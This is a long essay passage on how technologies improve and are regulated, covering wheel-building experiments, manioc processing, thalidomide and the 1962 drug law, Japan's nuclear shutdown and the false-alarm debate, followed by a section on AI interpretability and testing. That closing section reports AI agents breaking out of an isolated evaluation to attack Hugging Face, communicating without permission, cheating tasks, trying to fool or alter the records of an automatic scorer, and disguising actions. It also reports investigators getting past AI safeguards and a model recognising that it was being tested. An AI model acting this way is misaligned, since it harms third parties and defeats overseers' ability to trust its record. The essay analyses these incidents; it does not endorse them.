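A group of psychologists in Lyon doubted that the students' understanding had stayed flat. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, their account of the dispute, they explain that "no difference" was never the right answer in the Lille test. Students who expected each answer to be correct equally often would have chosen "no difference" about a third of the time and been wrong whenever they did. This would have lowered every generation's scores, so it doesn't by itself explain why they failed to rise, but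 it could have hidden a small improvement.

The Lyon group built a copy of the wheel and wrote two tests of 24 questions each, without that option. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) reported in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* that understanding rose along with the wheel's performance. They concluded that improvement depends on technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022) suggests that this ability may act as a filter, which people use to extract what is relevant from their own and other people's experience.

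A group in Gothenburg, Sweden, repeated the experiment with 90 people in 18 chains (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). They scored each participant's written theory from 0 to 4 for how well it described the two properties. The scores rose over the first four generations, and people who built faster wheels tended to write better theories. Results on the ten-question test were unrelated to either wheel speed or theory quality.

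Högberg and colleagues therefore call the original test flawed. Participants had practised building wheels, but in the test they had to compare wheels that somebody else had designed, and a person can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

The written theories are also an imperfect measure of understanding. Participants had read their predecessor's theory and could score well by repeating it. Someone who inherited a fast wheel could also describe where its weights were without knowing why those positions made it fast. The theories got worse in the fifth generation, which Högberg and colleagues attribute to a lack of motivation, since those participants knew nobody would read what they wrote.

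The Lyon and Gothenburg results weaken the claim that understanding doesn't grow as a device improves, but they don't show that understanding has to grow first. Högberg and colleagues report that in Lyon, people who worked on the wheel without help from a predecessor came to understand it better, while those who never worked on it understood it less well. Some of the understanding therefore came from working on the wheel, much as Carnot's theory came after the steam engine.

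### Improvement with nothing to understand

To test whether understanding causes improvement, researchers have to vary how much people can understand. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex did this with 900 people online in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*. Some adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others adjusted four sliders that followed the same hidden rules, without knowing that the task involved a wheel. For a third group, the computer assigned a random reward to each arrangement of the sliders, so there was no rule to discover.

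| Task | Average gain per generation, first experiment | Average gain per generation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1.23 pence | 0.74 pence |
| Sliders with the wheel's rules | 1.61 pence | 1.01 pence |
| Sliders with random rewards | 1.29 pence | 0.97 pence |

Rewards, which could reach 40 pence per attempt, rose even when they were assigned to arrangements at random. Each arrangement always earned the same amount within a chain, so people who found a good one by luck could keep it and pass it on. This is stronger evidence than the flat test scores from Lille because it doesn't depend on a test of understanding: nobody in this group could have had a correct theory. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such experiments, also concludes that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for improvement.

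Having a rule to discover still helped. In the first experiment, people whose sliders followed the wheel's rules earned about 11 pence more per attempt than those with random rewards. Part of this was luck, because people like symmetrical arrangements, which happened to work well. In the second experiment, Saral and colleagues removed that advantage by making one weight heavier and asking for the slowest wheel that would still roll down the track, and the difference fell to about 4 pence.

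In the second experiment, the people with a rule to discover made most of their progress in the first three generations. The best arrangements were close to ones in which the wheel didn't move and earned nothing. People had worked out roughly which way to move the weights. This led them towards the best designs but also towards failure, because they couldn't predict where the wheel would stop working. This is consistent with Mokyr's view that improvement stalls when people know too little about why a technique works.

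People who watched the wheel roll did no better than people who saw only sliders. The slider group learned what they needed from the pattern of rewards, without knowing what kind of machine they were adjusting.

There is similar evidence from outside the laboratory. *Cultural evolution* (2021) discusses a study of what hunters among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, understand about the mechanics of their bows. The results suggest that people can develop sophisticated technology without complete causal understanding. Saral and colleagues say the bow makers have a limited understanding of what makes a bow efficient.

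### Manioc and slow poison

A hunter who makes a bad bow finds out the first time he uses it, but people who prepare manioc badly may not find out for weeks or years. Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root that feeds hundreds of millions of people. Its bitter varieties release cyanide when crushed or chewed.

Indigenous cooks in the Colombian Amazon traditionally grate manioc roots, wash the pulp, separate the liquid from the solids, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for a couple of days before baking them. Together these steps remove most of the cyanide. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022) report in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses manioc processing as an example of a method that people pass on successfully without understanding the reasons for its steps.

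Trial and error, which made the wheel faster, would make these roots more dangerous to eat. Suppose a cook tries only boiling them. They taste less bitter and nobody falls ill that evening, so she concludes that the other steps are unnecessary. But boiling can leave enough cyanide to slowly damage her family's nerves or thyroid glands, and by the time anyone is ill she may not connect the illness with the food.

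Cooks who followed the traditional method of preparing manioc exactly were safe because they did not experiment. The track record they relied on covered only manioc prepared that way, so their success supports using a technology without understanding how it works, but gives little support for changing one without that understanding.

People sometimes have to change a method because their circumstances change. In the 1980s a better road to Kinshasa let villagers in part of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, sell more manioc in the city. To get it to market sooner, some began soaking the roots for one day instead of about three. Outbreaks of konzo followed. This disease suddenly and permanently paralyses the legs, and researchers link it to weeks of eating badly processed manioc on a low-protein diet.

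O'Madagain and Tomasello argue that people who know the reason for a technique can adapt it more safely. They imagine an apprentice who learns to wrap sinew around an arrow just below its stone tip. She thinks the sinew holds the tip on, but its main purpose is to stop the shaft from splitting. When she runs out of sinew, she uses a copper ring instead, and the shaft splits on the first impact. Unlike the people who shortened the soaking, she discovers her mistake immediately.

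It would have helped the villagers to know that the roots contained a poison and that soaking removed it, even if they didn't understand how cyanide affects the nerves. Chemists have since developed a simple paper test that changes colour in response to cyanide. With it, people can find out within a day whether a new way of preparing manioc is safe, instead of waiting to see who becomes ill.

### What a failed wheel costs

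The wheel experiments leave out most of what makes a technology hard to regulate. A student whose wheel didn't move earned nothing for that attempt but could go back to an earlier arrangement, so every mistake was reversible. Students also learned each result within about half a minute. Saral and colleagues add that their participants were improving an existing design, and that inventing a new one may require more reasoning.

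When failure does serious damage, people may be unable to try many designs and keep the best. O'Madagain and Tomasello give the example of a new knot for tying up a canoe. Only a storm would really test it, and a community can't risk losing canoes to find out. They suggest comparing the reasons for each knot instead, which puts no canoes at risk. But only 6 of the 56 inherited theories in the Lille experiment covered both properties of the wheel, so a convincing reason can easily be incomplete.

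People also learn less from failures than they could. In *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* (Nakawake and Kobayashi, 2022), participants designed virtual arrowheads over three rounds. In the second round, people who could look at better designs than their own scored an average of 822 out of a possible 1,000. People who could see only worse designs scored 638, not significantly more than the 626 scored by people who worked alone. They studied the bad designs for as long as others studied the good ones, and computer simulations showed that the bad designs contained useful information. Engineers may therefore learn little from a public record of accidents unless somebody analyses it, as the Franklin Institute did with exploding boilers.

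Finally, the students were trying to make the wheel fast, and nobody measured whether it was safe. If the fastest wheels broke apart and injured someone about once in a hundred runs, most chains would not see an injury in their 25 attempts and would pass the dangerous wheel on as an improvement.

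## What caution and permission have cost: statistical studies of regulation

The students who built wheels measured only speed, so they could have handed down a dangerous design without noticing. Doctors made a similar mistake with thalidomide, a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in 1957. It helped people sleep, an overdose rarely killed anyone, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to missing or shortened arms and legs in newborns. Thalidomide injured around 10,000 children, and many died soon after birth.

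American lawmakers responded by making companies prove more before they could sell a drug. Economists later tried to measure the losses this caused, and other researchers have done the same for nuclear power and chemicals. Their studies estimate what people lose by waiting for evidence and what they lose by going ahead without it, which the argument from human progress usually illustrates only with examples.

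### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The United States escaped most of the harm under an older law. Since 1938, companies had needed to show the FDA, the drug regulator, that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the agency did not object within a fixed time. The Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was thin and kept asking for more. Then British doctors reported that some long-term users were losing the feeling in their hands and feet, and she asked about that too. She was still waiting for good answers when the news about birth defects arrived. By then Merrell had given more than two million tablets to American doctors as experimental samples, and the FDA later counted 17 children in the country injured by the drug.

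Kelsey had no evidence about birth defects and no theory of how a sedative might cause them. She held the drug back because there was one unexplained sign of harm and the company could not show her that it was minor.

In October 1962 Congress amended the drug law. Companies now had to show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug was effective, in addition to showing that it was safe, and they could no longer sell it without the FDA's explicit approval. The main new requirement, proof of effectiveness, would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had campaigned against overpriced and useless medicines since 1959, and the thalidomide disaster won him the votes for part of his bill.

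A company today usually gives a new drug to a few dozen volunteers to find a tolerable dose, then to a few hundred patients, and then runs larger trials that compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. By convention, a useless drug should have no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one of these larger trials. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, which a useless drug would have at most a 1 in 1,600 chance (0.025 × 0.025) of achieving, but it does not require the company to explain why the drug works.

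### Peltzman's estimate

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) argued that the 1962 amendments had left patients worse off. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year containing a single new chemical, compared with 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Other new products, mostly new combinations of existing drugs, fell from 298 a year to 94.

This fall would have been good for patients if the missing drugs were all useless, so Peltzman estimated what the drugs would have been worth. He used consumer surplus, which is the most buyers would pay for something minus its price. A patient who would pay $50 for a $20 drug gains $30 by buying it, and she loses that $30 if nobody develops the drug. If the drug doesn't work, she wastes $20. Peltzman also used experts' evaluations of drugs. He concluded that patients had lost far more from the absence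 of good new drugs than they had saved by not buying bad ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all their drug spending.

Officials did not welcome such findings. The political scientist David Seidman, who followed the debate in 1977, said the policy community was extremely chilly toward attempts to weigh the law's costs against its benefits. He thought the balance was hard to assess because nobody could know the risks or benefits precisely and people valued them differently. Economists had doubts too. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) criticized Peltzman's work in a paper with the same title in the same journal.

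Factors other than the law may also have reduced the number of new drugs after 1962. Thalidomide frightened doctors and companies everywhere, and chemists may already have found many of the easiest drugs to discover. To separate these causes, economists later compared the United States with Britain, which had the same scare and the same science but looser rules in the 1960s. The number of new drugs relative to research spending fell in both countries, but more steeply in the United States. The amendments therefore probably explain only part of the decline that Peltzman measured.

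Some effects are also harder to estimate than others. Peltzman could estimate the value of missing drugs from the drugs that companies had introduced before 1962. The value of preventing a disaster through stricter testing is much harder to estimate, since nobody knows which of the abandoned drugs would have caused one. Officials are more likely to overlook the harm from missing drugs, because they can see a child whom a drug has injured but cannot identify the patients who died for lack of a treatment that a company never developed.

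Some of the delay comes from how companies and regulators organise testing, not from the standard of evidence. Before the amendments, developing a drug took a couple of years. By 1976 it took most of a decade and cost at least ten times as much. In 2020 companies developed covid-19 vaccines in under a year by running stages of testing in parallel and manufacturing doses before they had the results. Regulators followed the volunteers for a shorter time than usual, but the companies still tested the first vaccines on tens of thousands of people.

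### How strict should a drug trial be?

Peltzman judged one law by its effect on drugs as a whole. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, ask instead how strict the test should be for each disease. Regulators who rely on a trial can approve a useless drug (a type I error) or reject a good one (a type II error). With a fixed number of patients, making one error rarer makes the other more common. Isakov and colleagues use American data on the burden of each disease to estimate how harmful each error would be, and look for the threshold with the lowest expected harm.

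A simplified example shows how the costs determine the threshold. Suppose half the drugs that companies test are effective, and each trial is large enough to detect an effective drug 80 per cent of the time at the usual threshold of 2.5 per cent.

| Threshold | Useless drugs approved, out of 100 | Good drugs rejected, out of 100 | When this threshold is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 per cent | 2 or 3 | 20 | Approving a useless drug is about 5 times as bad as rejecting a good one |
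| 27.9 per cent | 28 | 1 | Rejecting a good drug is about 10 times as bad as approving a useless one |

The researchers calculated the higher figure for pancreatic cancer in a 2015 draft, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*. Most people with this cancer die soon, and the draft treats it as having no existing therapy, so patients have little to lose from a drug that does nothing and a lot to gain from one that works. For the less deadly prostate cancer, the draft finds that even 2.5 per cent is too lax. A similar calculation for a hypothetical trial of a heart-failure device, based partly on patients' own preferences, gave 3.2 per cent, close to the usual standard.

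The same threshold can therefore be too strict for one group of patients and too lax for another. An average over all drugs, like Peltzman's, does not show this difference.

These calculations assume that companies would test the same drugs whatever the threshold, which is a serious weakness if the threshold changes a lot. At 27.9 per cent, a company with a useless drug would have more than a one in four chance of getting it through a trial, so it might profit from testing drugs it did not believe in. If only a tenth of the drugs in the example worked, instead of half, the best threshold for the same costs would fall from 27.9 per cent to about 8.5. A mistaken approval may also be hard to correct, because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

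The FDA already regulates drugs somewhat differently depending on the disease. Since 1992 it has let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, provided that they later confirm the benefit. Some companies have taken many years to do so.

The FDA has also drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, in which researchers start from an estimate of how well a drug works and revise it as results come in. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) approves of the FDA's description of the starting estimate as information from before the study rather than somebody's subjective belief. Its author also wrote a short article on the draft with two others for the medical journal *JAMA*. The three think the method's main advantage is that researchers have to state openly what they already knew. If a drug had worked in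 adults, for example, researchers testing it in children could give that result an explicit weight. The regulator would still have to decide how bad each kind of error is.

### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

A striking recent estimate of the harm caution can do comes from Japan. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, and several reactors melted down. By May 2012 Japan had taken all its reactors out of service. They had supplied about 30 per cent of the country's electricity, and power companies replaced it by burning imported fossil fuels, which were more expensive.

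*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died because electricity became more expensive, using data from Japan's 21 largest cities, home to 28 per cent of the population. Prices rose by around 10 per cent in regions that had used almost no nuclear power and by up to 40 per cent in regions that had depended on it. The size of the rise depended on choices companies had made about power stations long before, so the researchers could treat it as independent of demand for electricity. People used less electricity a month or two after prices rose, especially in winter. When the researchers compared deaths at the same temperatures, they found that severe cold killed more people where electricity had become more expensive.

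The Cato Institute's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a summary by the same researchers, puts the increase at 1,280 or more deaths in those cities between 2011 and 2014. It reports 1,232 deaths from the evacuation after the accident and projects 130 from radiation, although nobody had yet attributed a death directly to radiation. The researchers concluded that ending nuclear production had done more harm than good.

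For the period studied, this conclusion depends on extrapolating from the 21 cities to the rest of the country, because the cities' figure of 1,280 is slightly less than the accident's total of 1,362. The national figure would be about 4,600 if people elsewhere responded in the same way, but they may not have, since homes, heating and the age of the population differ between large cities and the countryside.

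A bigger problem is that closing reactors after the accident could only prevent future accidents, so the harm from the shutdown should be weighed against the harm those accidents would have done. Even if the shutdown had been certain to prevent another accident exactly as deadly as Fukushima, it would, by the national figure, have caused more deaths than it prevented. But people who wanted the reactors closed also feared a worse accident. Within weeks of the tsunami, a senior official had prepared a scenario for the prime minister in which people as far away as Tokyo might have had to leave. The study gives no probability for an accident of that kind.

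The evacuation deaths are also difficult to classify. Many of the dead were old or ill people who did not survive the move or the conditions afterwards, and some would probably have been safer at home. If their deaths are attributed to caution rather than to the accident, the case against caution is stronger. Counting deaths from the extra fossil fuel pollution would strengthen it further, because the estimate covers only deaths linked to electricity prices.

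*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) also found that the shutdown led to deaths, in this case through campaigns to save electricity. To avoid blackouts, the Japanese government set regional targets and urged people to use fans, or to set their air conditioners no lower than 28 °C. The targets depended largely on how much nuclear power a region had used. Tokyo's was 15 per cent in 2011, while Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, had no target. The study compared deaths at given temperatures as these targets changed, and estimated that the campaigns led to about 7,710 early deaths a year, particularly during extreme heat.

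That is several times the yearly toll implied by the other study, which found little effect in summer. He and Tanaka suggest that the results differ because they measured people's whole response, not just their response to prices. They estimate that higher prices explain only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use. Appeals to save energy mattered more. In one survey, 71 per cent of people in the Tokyo area said they had set their air conditioners to a higher temperature.

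Both studies are good evidence that a precaution can kill people whom nobody considered when adopting it. They also suggest that some of these deaths were avoidable even with the reactors closed. The government could have subsidised heating for poor households and told old people to ignore the campaign on hot days.

The figures do not apply directly to new technologies, because Japan gave up something that tens of millions of people already relied on, the situation Collingridge warned about. A country that declines to build its first reactor may lose a lot over time, but it does not have to replace a third of its electricity supply within 14 months, as Japan had to.

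### Warnings that officials ignored

The best-known evidence for acting sooner comes from two volumes of case studies published by the European Environment Agency, the second of which is *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The first, published in 2001, covered hazards to workers, the public and the environment between 1896 and 2000. According to its closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked each contributor when the first credible warning appeared and what the authorities then did or failed to do.

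Asbestos is one of the clearest cases. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm asbestos dust did to workers, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. In the Netherlands, researchers estimated that a ban in 1965, when a link between asbestos and one cancer was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved €19 billion compared with the ban in 1993. Employers could have ventilated workshops or wet the dust without a theory of cancer, and either measure would have been cheap compared with a ban.

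The editors chose hazards that had turned out to be real, so their cases show that waiting for proof can be disastrous, but not how often early warnings are right. Suppose the authorities of the last century received a number of warnings as credible as Deane's, and 14 were correct. Acting on all of them would have been an excellent policy if there were 20, but might have been ruinous if there were 1,000. To know which was closer to the truth, someone would have to count the warnings that turned out to be wrong.

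### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The editors of the 2001 volume had looked for false alarms. They invited industry representatives to submit cases in which a precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, then searched more systematically, and Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, presented the results again in the 2013 volume. (Joel Tickner also co-wrote the handbook on the precautionary principle that called it a speed bump.)

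They collected 88 cases that critics had described as over-regulation, mostly from a handful of books. A case counted as a false positive only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 qualified. The table gives the number of cases in each category of their published list.

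| Verdict of Hansen and Tickner | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
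| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four have little to do with restricting a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more maize because it expected a fungal disease to destroy much of the crop again, but the disease turned out to be milder. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers in New Jersey and killed one, the government set out to vaccinate all Americans. About 40 million had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because more of them than expected were developing a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the nerve disease and six deaths. The flu epidemic never came, and the programme eventually cost more than $200 million, including compensation. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer, which would have preserved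 the option value of waiting. The head of the programme feared that distributing it would then take too long.

The other two did restrict a technology. Food irradiation kills bacteria and insects with radiation. American regulators approved no new uses of it for about twenty years after a review found that animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving young. Later reviews found the food safe. From 1977 saccharin, an artificial sweetener, had to carry a cancer warning in the United States because it caused bladder cancer in rats. It was sold before anyone understood how it did this, but scientists eventually worked out that the mechanism does not seem to matter in humans, which helped to clear it.

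Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid justified precautions. But their method makes false positives hard to find. A case counts as one only after scientists are confident that there is no danger, and they seldom reach that point. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless and regulators had acted on each, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent of the list. At least one of their classifications now looks outdated. They list genetically modified organisms as uncertain, but in 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from such crops were riskier to eat than other foods.

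The 28 real risks are also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that many of them are highly uncertain and that some have never been shown to cause harm. He says the 2007 review treats regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as proven causes. By such criteria, he argues, even a nonexistent risk could count as real, which might explain why the review found so few false positives.

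Sorting cases into real and unreal risks also hides how large each risk was. Critics had claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A government research programme found in 1996 that acid rain had damaged some sensitive forests at high altitude, but that most forests were not known to be suffering. Hansen and Tickner rightly count this as a real risk, but that doesn't mean every measure against acid rain was worth its cost.

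Even without these problems, four out of 88 would only be the rate at which a particular set of complaints passed a strict test. Measuring how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary would require a list of all precautionary regulations, including those that nobody complained about.

### Is one policy generally cheaper?

The studies' results can't simply be added up, because they measure different kinds of decision. The false-alarm review counts cases in which officials suspected a particular hazard. The 1962 amendments applied to all new drugs, whether or not anyone suspected a hazard, so the losses that Peltzman estimated could never appear on a list of alarms. If the amendments kept another thalidomide off the market, that benefit won't appear in a volume of late lessons either, because the drug injured nobody and was never identified as dangerous.

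A general rule can also do more harm than a single false alarm. The mistaken warning on saccharin affected one product, and people could use other sweeteners. Hansen and Tickner observe that false positives do less damage when there are alternatives. A rule that delays every new medicine delays treatment for many patients every year, including those who have no alternative. But acting too late can be more expensive than a false alarm. By the Dutch estimate, acting late on asbestos cost the Netherlands far more than the whole swine flu programme cost the United States.

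The evidence doesn't support a general preference for caution or for permission. It is strongest where researchers could compare both kinds of error for the same decision, as Isakov and colleagues did for drug trials. Their answer depended on the disease, and it would also depend on what a given drug is used for.

In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave thalidomide to a leprosy patient who could not sleep and noticed that the man's painful skin sores were healing. The FDA approved the drug for this complication of leprosy in 1998, twelve years before researchers identified the protein it acts on to cause birth defects. But doctors already knew that birth defects were the worst harm and that they came from taking the drug during pregnancy, so the FDA required women who could become pregnant to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. In Brazil, where leprosy patients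 had been able to get thalidomide for decades under weaker controls, some patients shared their tablets, and more children were born with the same defects.

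## What tests and incidents show about AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that make them can't fully explain them, just as the doctors who prescribed thalidomide for leprosy couldn't fully explain the drug. Tests and accidents have begun to show how much else the companies know about their models.

### Why developers can't explain their own models

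An ordinary computer program does what its programmers wrote. If a delivery app adds a tip to the bill, somebody wrote an instruction to do that, and another programmer can find and read it.

Developers train a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a large network of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights are random at first, so the network produces nonsense. A program gives the network a piece of text, has it predict the next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

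The developers know each step of this procedure and can look up every weight, but they usually can't say what a given weight is for. The program keeps whatever scores well, whether or not a person could follow it, much as the students in Lille kept the faster wheels, though they had only four weights to move.

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* compares creating an AI model to growing a plant, where the grower chooses the soil and the trellis but not the exact shape of the branches. He calls developers' lack of understanding of their models "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That claim is too strong, because doctors still can't fully explain how ether works as an anaesthetic, and farmers bred new kinds of wheat for thousands of years before anyone had heard of genes.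 AI models are unusual because their makers can inspect every part and still not know why a model produced one word rather than another.

Amodei says that because AI models are opaque, developers can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. They also find it hard to prove that a danger is real, since they can't observe deceptive reasoning inside a model as it happens. Opacity therefore deprives both sides of the dispute over AI of evidence, and doesn't itself prove that AI is dangerous or safe.

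### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. They began with image-recognition models, where they found single units, or "neurons", that responded to recognisable things. One detected cars, partly by responding to wheels underneath.

Language models were harder to interpret because most of their neurons responded to unrelated words and ideas. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. They later found a mathematical method that picks out combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to something a person can name, such as hesitation. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts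 or more, in which case the researchers had found about 3 per cent at most.

Researchers can also change a feature and see how the model's output changes. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in conversations about other things. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

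More recently, researchers have traced how features act on one another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates the "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". By April 2025, researchers had found only a small number of these chains, called circuits, by hand. Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

He doesn't propose waiting until somebody has mapped them all. He wants a kind of brain scan that would probably detect tendencies such as lying or seeking power. Such a scan would be closer to the paper test for cyanide in manioc than to a theory of how the plant makes its poison. In an early exercise, one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some using interpretability tools, but they had the advantage of knowing that there was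 a flaw to find.

Amodei was willing to bet that a reliable scan would exist sometime between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in models by 2027. He thought extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

A case from the summer of 2026 suggests that developers were still far from explaining a failure in this way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) tries to explain why the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) broke into another company's computers. OpenAI's investigators reviewed what the models had written and done, and reached tentative conclusions about the cause. They believe that agents learned to communicate without permission because OpenAI had trained some agents to work in teams. They also say that training rewarded a related kind of cheating, which "may have contributed". These are reasonable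 inferences from behaviour, but nobody has traced the suggested causes to anything inside the model.

### The case from medicine

The best argument that accurate tools don't always need an explanation comes from medicine. Suppose a program detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Its developers trained it on pictures that specialists had labelled, then tested it on new pictures for which they knew the right answer. If it finds more cases than an eye doctor and raises no more false alarms, a hospital that refuses to use it because nobody can explain how it works will let some patients go blind.

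Doctors already rely on treatments and judgements they cannot fully explain. They have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for more than half a century without being sure why it helps, as they once did with aspirin for pain. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an old woman with two other diseases may not be able to say exactly which facts led to the decision, and another good doctor might decide differently.

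Explanations have also misled doctors. For decades surgeons removed far more than the tumour from women with breast cancer, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial of the supplements early because the people taking them were developing more cancer. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most of them had some theory behind them.

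The argument supports using a tool only for the task at which tests have shown it to be accurate. Researchers should test the tool on data from different places, compare it with ordinary care in a proper trial, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it.

These conditions matter because an accurate prediction can be dangerous when someone uses it for another purpose. One neural network estimated the risk of death for patients with pneumonia and ranked those with asthma as safer than average. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the ranking to decide who could go home, some of these patients would have died. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. As a defender of opaque tools could point out, the network's prediction was accurate and the mistake would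 lie in using it to allocate care. But somebody has to notice that the prediction is unsuitable for that purpose, which is easier with a model that people can read.

Other critics point out that a tool can be accurate in tests without benefiting patients. Doctors have to interpret its results and patients have to accept them, so a slightly less accurate tool that they understand could do more good. A trial that measures patients' health as well as correct diagnoses would settle this for each tool.

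### Why a good record is harder to get for frontier AI

The eye program only takes in a photograph and returns a diagnosis. A frontier model can write a poem, plan a holiday or operate a computer for days, so its developers can test only a sample of what it might do, and have to judge how far the results apply to the rest.

A medicine also stays the same, so its record grows from year to year, whereas AI companies replace their models and change the safeguards around them, sometimes within months. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, tested four widely used AI services. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that safeguards on all four responded to the investigators' requests, for example by refusing them. The investigators still got past each service's safeguards in less than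 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had tested the services at a single point in time, with too few trials for statistical significance. Even so, one success was enough to refute the claim that the safeguards always work. A failure would have shown much less, because someone else might have succeeded on the next attempt.

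The reports on OpenAI's agents contain unusually good evidence of what tests can miss. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but some of them got out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

The agents misbehaved mainly when they were stuck. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. OpenAI also found that some agents tried riskier strategies as they put more reasoning into a task, and that the agents that misbehaved most had used an enormous amount. A shorter test with solvable tasks could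 have found no misbehaviour.

A model's record also depends on the software around it. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into infrastructure during these tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and controls of the public version of ChatGPT. That is encouraging for ChatGPT's users, but a good record in public use may not apply to the same model inside the company.

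An AI model, unlike a drug in a clinical trial, may recognise that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to some of its testers that it thought they were testing it. Recognising a test can make the results misleading, as happened with diesel cars sold by Volkswagen, whose engineers deliberately designed software to detect an official emissions test and clean up the exhaust only while the test lasted. A model might learn something similar without anyone intending it, if training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests.

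OpenAI's agents reasoned about how the company would grade them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They did the work for METR, which evaluates AI models, with help from the research group Redwood. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it. They believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it or alter the records. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not included the check they expected, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

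In about 7 per cent of the records, agents managed to disguise some of their actions, though only on a small scale. This matters to anyone who judges a model by its track record, because disguised actions can make that record inaccurate.

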